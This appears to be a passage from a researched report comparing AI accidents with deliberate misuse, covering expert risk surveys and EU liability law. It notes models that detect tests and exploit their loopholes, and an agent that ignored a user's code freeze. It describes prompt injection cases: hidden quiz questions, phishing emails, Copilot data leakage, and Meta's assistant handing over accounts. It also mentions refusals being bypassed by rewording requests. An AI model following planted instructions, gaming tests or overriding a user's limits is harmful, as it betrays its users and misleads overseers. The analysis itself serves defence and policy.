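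The records also contain little information about causes. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) points out that existing databases do not systematically collect what an investigator would need to explain an agent's failure, such as the reasoning the agent wrote before it acted. The NTSB could reconstruct the Tempe crash to a tenth of a second, whereas a typical database entry is based on news articles.

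Incident counts are an even poorer measure of severity. In one scam on Atherton's list, a man in Ohio reportedly authorised $20,000 in charges after seeing a fake Elton John. His case and Arup's each count as one incident, although Arup lost about 1,250 times as much. Booth cites an estimate that xAI's chatbot Grok was producing 6,700 sexualised images an hour in the weeks after an update in December 2025. Allmendinger and colleagues count a continuous episode as one incident, so a single entry could cover all the victims of such an episode.

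Severity ratings would be more useful if reviewers agreed on them more. In MIT's June test, the two reviewers' agreement on severity was only 0.31, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. An earlier analysis by MIT's *AI Incident Tracker* found that malicious actors were behind a growing share of the incidents that did moderate or severe harm of several kinds at once. This suggests that the growth in misuse includes more than petty fraud, but the finding depends on similar severity ratings.

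### Which risks worry experts most

Past incidents provide little evidence about severity, and none about disasters that have not happened yet, so the other source of evidence is expert opinion. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 272 specialists in AI risk in three rounds from September to November 2025. The experts considered the same 24 types of risk that Allmendinger and colleagues used. For each risk in their own field, they divided 100 points among five levels of harm, from negligible (1) to catastrophic (5), according to how likely they thought each level was over the next five years. After each round, they saw the others' answers and reasons and could change their own.

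A catastrophe here meant, for example, more than a million deaths or losses of more than $100 billion. These were the five risks with the highest average severity if governments and companies carry on as they are:

| Risk | Average severity | Chance of catastrophe by 2030 (95% interval) | How the harm would come about |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% (16.9–26.4) | Misuse, malfunction or a system with the wrong goals |
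| Competitive dynamics | 3.49 | 16.6% (12.0–21.6) | A race in which developers release unsafe systems |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% (15.1–27.5) | Misuse |
| Power centralisation | 3.47 | 18.0% (12.1–24.8) | AI concentrates wealth and power in a few hands |
| False information | 3.44 | 12.8% (8.9–18.1) | Systems mislead people inadvertently |

Only one of the five is purely misuse. Competitive dynamics and power centralisation are largely structural, false information is mostly accidental, and dangerous capabilities could cause harm whether or not anyone intended it. Fraud, the most common form of misuse in MIT's records, is not among them. The scores are so close that the order within the table means little.

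The researchers also asked every expert to name the three risks that worried them most, inside or outside their own field. The most common choice was weapons and cyberattacks, but only 27% named it. Power centralisation followed with 24%, and disinformation and mass influence, another kind of misuse, with 22%. Specialists evidently take misuse very seriously but do not regard it as most of the problem.

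The percentages deserve less trust than the comparison. The experts put the chance of catastrophe at 10% or more for 18 of the 24 risks. Saeri and colleagues warn against combining these figures, because the outcomes are probably correlated and they did not ask the experts for a combined figure. If the risks were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe by 2030 would be at least 1 − 0.9¹⁸, or about 85%. They also note that specialists tend to give extreme outcomes higher probabilities than forecasters with good track records do, and that experts who volunteer for such a survey may be unusually worried.

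The surveyed experts also rated how responsible different groups are for addressing each risk. For nearly all the risks, including malicious use, they gave developers of general-purpose AI one of the two highest ratings, and they rated governments, regulators and standards bodies similarly. These ratings are compatible with blaming the criminal for the crime, because Saeri and colleagues defined responsibility partly by who has the skills and resources to address a risk. A developer, for example, can change a model that thousands of criminals might use.

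## How preventing misuse differs from preventing accidents

Preventing accidents and preventing misuse are different jobs for a developer, because accidents happen by chance, while a criminal can search for the failure he needs.

### Chance and search

Some invented numbers show the difference. Suppose an AI assistant does something harmful once in every 100,000 uses. A million ordinary uses will bring about ten such failures, scattered among people who did not want them, and many will happen when little is at stake. Now suppose somebody wants the assistant to fail and makes 100,000 independent attempts. The chance that at least one succeeds is

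1 − (1 − 0.00001)¹⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63,

or 63%. He can also see which attempt worked and use it again. If it goes on to work half the time, he can try it on 1,000 victims and expect about 500 successes, while honest users still meet one failure in 100,000.

The 63% figure assumes that every attempt has the same independent chance, that he can tell when one has worked, and that nobody stops him. If the program always responds to the same input in the same way, repeating a failed attempt is useless, so he has to keep varying what he tries. If he learns from near misses, he may need only a few dozen attempts. If the company blocks every account after 100 attempts, his chance falls to about 0.1%, but using 1,000 stolen accounts would raise it back to 63%. Accidents may not be independent either. All 950 copies of Cruise's software had the same fault, so any car in the fleet could have made the same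 mistake in the same situation.

Repairs also affect accidents and misuse differently. Suppose the developer removes nine tenths of the failures. Honest users now have one accident per million uses instead of ten. The searcher's chance of success in 100,000 attempts falls from 63% to about 10%, but he can get back to 63% by making a million attempts, so the repair has mainly raised his costs. If each attempt costs him one cent, his average spending before the first success rises from $1,000 to $10,000. A prize of $5,000 no longer justifies the search, but a prize of $50,000 still does.

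A developer can estimate a system's accident rate by testing it on a random sample of ordinary tasks. If it passes *n* tests without a failure, the true rate is below about 3/*n* with 95% confidence, so 300,000 clean tests would put the rate below one failure in 100,000 uses. These tests would reveal very little about the risk from someone searching for a way to misuse the system, because his inputs are not a random sample. To learn about that risk, testers have to attack the system themselves, which the industry calls *red-teaming*. If they find nothing, they know only that any flaws were too hard to find in the time they had.

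Both kinds of test have become less trustworthy. Bengio and colleagues report that models now more often distinguish a test from real use and exploit loopholes in the test, so developers may release a model without noticing what it can do.

### Instructions from a stranger

The man in Searle's room cannot mistake a question for a rule, because the rules are in English and the questions are in Chinese. A language model has no such protection, because its user's request and the email it is supposed to summarise both reach it as text, often in the same language. In *prompt injection*, somebody plants instructions in material that an AI assistant will read, and the assistant follows them as if they came from its user.

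Howard (2026), in *The Attack That Arrived as a Footnote*, describes a harmless version. Two assistants, Claude and Codex, were preparing worked answers to a school algebra quiz. The printed page had five questions and an optional challenge. One version of the file also contained a problem that was invisible on the page but readable by software extracting the text. Both assistants got the algebra right and noticed something odd about the document, but they solved the hidden problem anyway.

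Howard hid the problem on purpose, but the same thing could happen by accident. A teacher might reuse an old file that still contains a hidden question from last year, and hand out an answer sheet that includes the answer to it. If the assistant could also change files, it might follow a forgotten note about clearing out a folder and delete somebody's data.

Criminals exploit the same weakness deliberately. *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Underhill, 2026) reported in August that criminals were developing tools to exploit it. Two months later, *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails* (Mascellino, 2026) reported that the security company Barracuda had found real phishing emails with hidden instructions. The senders were trying to manipulate both the recipients and their AI assistants.

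*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* reports that in 2025 security researchers planted instructions in an email and got Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant for office work, to give away sensitive information without its user's knowledge. This was a security test rather than a theft, so it shows that such an attack was possible but does not count as a harm.

In April 2026, hackers tricked Meta's support assistant for Instagram with ordinary requests rather than hidden text. Allmendinger and colleagues describe how the assistant let them past its identity checks and gave them control of other people's accounts, including those of everyday users, the retailer Sephora and the former Obama White House. Some accounts were put up for sale, and others carried pro-Iranian messages. Eleven weeks earlier, Meta had warned investors about both attacks and accidents in a single phrase, "prompt injection,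 errors, and other issues related to AI agents".

An honest customer could have set off the same failure by mistyping her username when she asked for help, leading the assistant to give her a stranger's account. That would be an accident, probably a rare one, and she would probably report it. The hackers caused the mistake on purpose and could repeat it.

Human support staff also fall for false stories, but if one clerk is fooled, the next may not be. An AI assistant is in effect the same for every customer, so a story that works once may work thousands of times before the company changes the assistant.

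### What each remedy can stop

When an outsider hijacks an AI assistant, the user is honest and would stop the harm if she saw it coming. Many precautions against accidents therefore also protect her from the outsider. They fail when the user is the criminal, because he wants the harmful result and will approve it.

| Remedy | The system makes a mistake | An outsider hijacks an honest user's assistant | The user is a criminal |
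|---|---|---|---|
| Reliability testing | Finds common failures | Finds few flaws unless testers attack on purpose | May give him a better tool |
| Narrow permissions | Limit the damage | Limit the damage | Help if the victim set them |
| Confirmation steps | Work if the user pays attention | Work if the user pays attention | He confirms |
| Backups | Restore lost data | Restore data, but cannot undo a theft | Restore the victim's data, but cannot undo a theft |
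| Limits on who gets access | Reduce exposure | Do little, since the user has access | Keep some criminals out |
| Refusals | Do little | Work if the planted request looks harmful | Slow him down |
| Account monitoring | May reveal a pattern | May reveal a pattern | Can end his access |
| Stronger defences for targets | Do little | Help if the assistant cannot switch them off | Protect people whatever tool he uses |

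There is some evidence for the accident remedies, but much of it comes from single cases. Surviving copies of PocketOS's data limited a potential disaster to a weekend of disruption, and Volvo's own braking system avoided the Tempe collision in most of the company's simulations. The effect of testing is better documented when someone outside the company publishes the results. Allmendinger and colleagues cite a study in which AI companies narrowed the gaps in their systems' error rates after an independent audit made those gaps public. They also cite a finding that injuries in American mines fell after operators had to disclose their safety records in financial filings. Publicity works on companies that have customers and investors to lose, but it would have much less effect on a fraudster.

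Confirmation steps depend on a person paying attention, and the safety driver in Tempe was not paying attention. If an agent asks its user for permission 200 times a day and only one request matters, she may well approve that one without reading it. Asking only before irreversible actions would give her more reason to read each request.

In Anthropic's own tests, published in August 2025, planted attacks hijacked its experimental browser agent 23.6% of the time without added safeguards and 11.2% of the time with them. Halving the failure rate would be a large improvement if the failures were accidents. But an attacker with 20 independent attempts at those rates would have had a 99.5% chance of succeeding at least once without the safeguards, and still about 91% with them. Newer agents resist these attacks better, but where attempts take little effort, attackers can still raise their chance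 of success by repeating them.

Refusals and monitoring have a mixed record against criminal users. The amateur whose logs OALABS recovered usually got around a refusal by rewording his request, and Anthropic found the espionage group only after some of its break-ins had succeeded. Limits on access can also be evaded, as when the activist who attacked European parties used keys stolen from other customers. Each of these measures slows attackers down, which may be enough to protect targets of little value to them.

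The defence with the most convincing numbers is *multi-factor authentication*, which does not involve AI and asks for a second proof of identity in addition to a password. In a 2023 analysis of business accounts, Microsoft researchers estimated that it cut the risk of a break-in by more than 99%, and by more than 98% even when the password had already leaked. Microsoft sells such protection, and the study predates today's hacking agents. But many of the AI-assisted break-ins began with stolen passwords, and a second proof of identity makes a stolen password less useful whether a person or an AI enters it. An AI assistant that can reset logins can undo this protection, as Meta's did.

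Comparable measurements are hard to find for most of the other remedies. In a foreword to the report by Bengio and colleagues, the Indian minister Ashwini Vaishnaw calls the world's frameworks for managing AI risk "still immature", with limited quantitative benchmarks. Companies therefore have to guess, in part, which protections to adopt first. Narrow permissions are a good place to start because they reduce the damage whether it comes from a confused agent or an attacker. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* gives an example of each danger. An agent with broad access to its user's computer changed the system until the machine no longer worked, though nobody had attacked it. Attackers can also exploit an agent's unnecessary access to reach sensitive information.

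### When one remedy weakens another

Reliability helps whoever is using the system. Suppose an agent needs to complete 20 steps in a row and gets each one right 95% of the time. It will finish about 36% of its jobs (0.95²⁰). If an update raises the success rate for each step to 99%, it will finish about 82%. Out of every 100 jobs, a bookkeeper using the agent will then have 18 go wrong instead of 64, and a fraudster using it will complete 82 instead of 36.

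The same is true of obedience. An agent that obeyed Lemkin's freeze would have left his database alone, but a criminal also wants an agent that follows orders. Developers can avoid part of this conflict by making obedience selective. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* describes *instruction hierarchies*, in which a model puts the developer's instructions ahead of the user's, and the user's ahead of anything it reads in an email or on a web page. This should help against instructions planted by a stranger, but it helps against a criminal user only if the developer has forbidden what he asks for and the model recognises the request as forbidden.

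When developers reward a model for refusing harmful requests, it may also refuse innocent ones. The security researchers who studied the amateur's logs ran into blocks themselves. A refusal can even cause an accident, for example if a model won't tell a worried parent which dose of a medicine is poisonous. To prevent misuse, a developer has to accept some mistaken refusals. How many depends on what the model could help a criminal do, and far more are justified for requests about making nerve agents than for questions about painkillers.

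Publishing the details of a failure can help prevent accidents, but it might also help people misuse a system. The NTSB published a detailed account of the Tempe crash, and other companies could check their own cars for the same faults without helping anyone who wanted to hurt pedestrians. An equally detailed account of how an AI assistant was hijacked might help other criminals copy the attack. Software companies usually fix a flaw before publishing the details. That works when a fix exists, but it is harder when the flaw is a general tendency of language models to follow whatever looks like an instruction.

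### Who answers for the harm

Criminal law fits misuse much better than accidents, because most serious crimes require intent or at least recklessness. A person who breaks into a bank's network commits a crime whether he types the commands himself or has an agent do it, though the police still have to find him. Uber had halved the crew of its self-driving test cars and disabled their built-in automatic braking before one of them killed Elaine Herzberg, but prosecutors decided in 2019 that there was no basis for charging the company. They did charge the safety driver, who pleaded guilty in 2023 to endangerment, which in Arizona means recklessly putting another person at substantial risk of death or injury. She got three years of supervised probation.

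Victims of an accident can also sue for *negligence*. They have to show that somebody owed them reasonable care, failed to provide it and so caused their loss. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia applied this test to a chatbot's advice. The airline's chatbot had wrongly told Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had died, that he could buy a full-price ticket and claim the reduced bereavement fare afterwards. The airline suggested that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, responsible for its own actions. The tribunal rejected this, found the airline liable for negligent misrepresentation and ordered it to pay about C$812, including interest and fees.

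The sum was small and the decision does not bind other courts, but the reasoning matters. If the tribunal had held the chatbot responsible for itself, Moffatt would have had nobody to collect from. The tribunal asked whether the airline had taken reasonable care to make sure its information was accurate, and did not have to decide whether the chatbot understood his question.

Courts can also divide responsibility. In August 2025 a federal jury in Miami considered a 2019 crash in which a Tesla killed a young woman, Naibel Benavides Leon, and badly injured her boyfriend. The driver had switched on Autopilot, the car's driver-assistance system, and was looking for a phone he had dropped. The jury put 67% of the blame on him and 33% on Tesla. It set compensation at $129 million, of which Tesla's share was about $43 million, and added $200 million in punitive damages against the company, which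 said it would appeal. The verdict conflicts with the view that the danger lies only in people, because the jury thought Tesla should have designed the system, and warned its users, with such drivers in mind.

### A new European rule on defective software

*Product liability* lets a victim claim from the manufacturer of a defective product without proving that anyone was careless. The European Union's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2024), which member countries have to write into their own laws, now explicitly treats software as a product. A product is defective if it does not provide the safety that people are entitled to expect, and courts have to consider its cybersecurity and its reasonably foreseeable use. After a correction included in *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), the directive covers products placed on the market after 8 December 2026. Older products remain under the rules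 from 1985.

The directive treats a hijacked assistant differently from an assistant in criminal hands. Suppose a couple in Lyon lose their family photographs, and recovering them costs €2,000. There are several ways it could have happened:

- *Their own agent deletes the photographs while tidying a folder.* They can claim from its manufacturer if the agent was defective.
- *A hacker hijacks their agent with a planted message.* If a weakness in the agent made it defective, the manufacturer still owes the full €2,000, even if a judge thinks the hacker was 90% to blame. The directive does not let a third party's act reduce what the victim receives.
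- *A criminal uses his own agent to break into their computer.* They can sue him if anyone finds him, but a claim against the company that made his agent would be much harder. The agent did what its user wanted, and an introductory note in the directive describes foreseeable use in terms of "lawful and readily predictable human behaviour".

No court has yet applied the new rules to such a case, and judges may disagree about what safety people can expect from an agent. But the rules clearly point toward holding a manufacturer responsible if its product was too easy to hijack, even when a malicious hacker caused the harm. In the Tesla case, a similar rule would have let the victims claim all $129 million from the company, which could then have tried to recover the driver's share from him, although European courts usually award far smaller sums.

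Victims also have an easier time proving their case. If the technology is so complex that proving a defect would be excessively difficult, they may only have to show that a defect was likely. They do not have to explain how an AI system works inside, which its own developers often cannot do either. The manufacturer can challenge the claim, and it is not liable if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time. It would struggle to make that argument about vulnerability to prompt injection in general, because researchers had described the problem by 2023.

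The couple would be better protected than PocketOS, because the directive compensates only individuals and excludes the loss of data used for professional purposes. A European car rental firm that lost its bookings would have to rely on its contracts or on national negligence law. Those contracts may well limit the supplier's liability to the firm, but a supplier cannot limit its liability to the couple by contract.

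The European Commission also wanted to make negligence claims easier. It proposed an AI Liability Directive in 2022 but listed it for withdrawal in February 2025 because it saw no prospect of agreement, according to Taylor Wessing's *New product liability risks for AI products*. The directive might have helped businesses harmed by somebody else's AI system, among others.

### Foreseeable misuse and the duties in force

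Liability law mostly acts after the damage, while the EU's AI Act is meant to prevent it. The Act uses two ideas that do not depend on anybody's intentions, both defined in the European Commission's *Article 3*. A system's *intended purpose* is the use its provider describes in the instructions, advertising and technical documents. *Reasonably foreseeable misuse* is use outside that purpose that "may result from reasonably foreseeable human behaviour" or from interaction with other systems. Providers of high-risk systems will have to assess the risks of both.

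"Misuse" in this legal sense need not involve a wish to do harm. A driver who watches television while a car steers itself is misusing the car if the instructions require drivers to watch the road, and Uber's own checks had shown that such behaviour was foreseeable. A provider therefore cannot avoid the problem just by writing strict instructions. The definition is also wider in one respect than the note on foreseeable use in the liability directive, because it does not require the behaviour to be lawful. A provider may have to plan for a crime it can foresee, even if the victims could not claim under the directive.

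A company can also change a system's intended purpose without noticing. CEE Legal Matters' *How AI's Intended Purpose Could Define Companies' EU Regulatory Burden* gives the example of a company whose staff use Microsoft's Copilot to screen job applications, although Microsoft's terms forbid it. Because screening CVs is a high-risk use, the company could become the provider of a high-risk system and take on a provider's duties. The lawyer Barry Scannell calls this a potential "massive time bomb". This would at least make the company responsible for choosing a risky use that Microsoft had ruled out.

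Most of these duties have not started. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, explains that lawmakers postponed the high-risk rules partly because the technical standards were late. By then only one of the standards had appeared, on how providers should manage quality. These are the main dates for the Act and the liability directive:

| Starting date | What starts | Applies in December 2026? |
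|---|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | Bans on eight practices, including social scoring and harmful manipulation | Yes |
| 2 August 2025 | Rules for general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots | Yes |
| 2 August 2026 | Most other rules, and enforcement of the rules that apply | Yes |
| 2 December 2026 | A ban on AI systems that make sexual images of people without consent, or child abuse material | Yes |
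| 9 December 2026 | Liability for defective software under the new directive | Yes, for products placed on the market from that day |
| 2 December 2027 | Duties for high-risk uses, such as screening job applicants | No |
| 2 August 2028 | Duties for high-risk AI built into products that other safety laws cover | No |

The newest ban, listed ninth among the prohibited practices in the European Commission's *AI Act*, covers apps that make fake nudes as well as the people who abuse them. Stopping the sale of these apps may prevent more harm than prosecuting their users one by one. Few honest users lose anything, because the apps have hardly any other use. Banning a general-purpose coding agent would take a useful tool away from many more honest users.

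The high-risk list also includes systems that help decide who gets essential public services. It would probably cover a risk model like the one in the Dutch benefits office, but the duties will not apply for another year.
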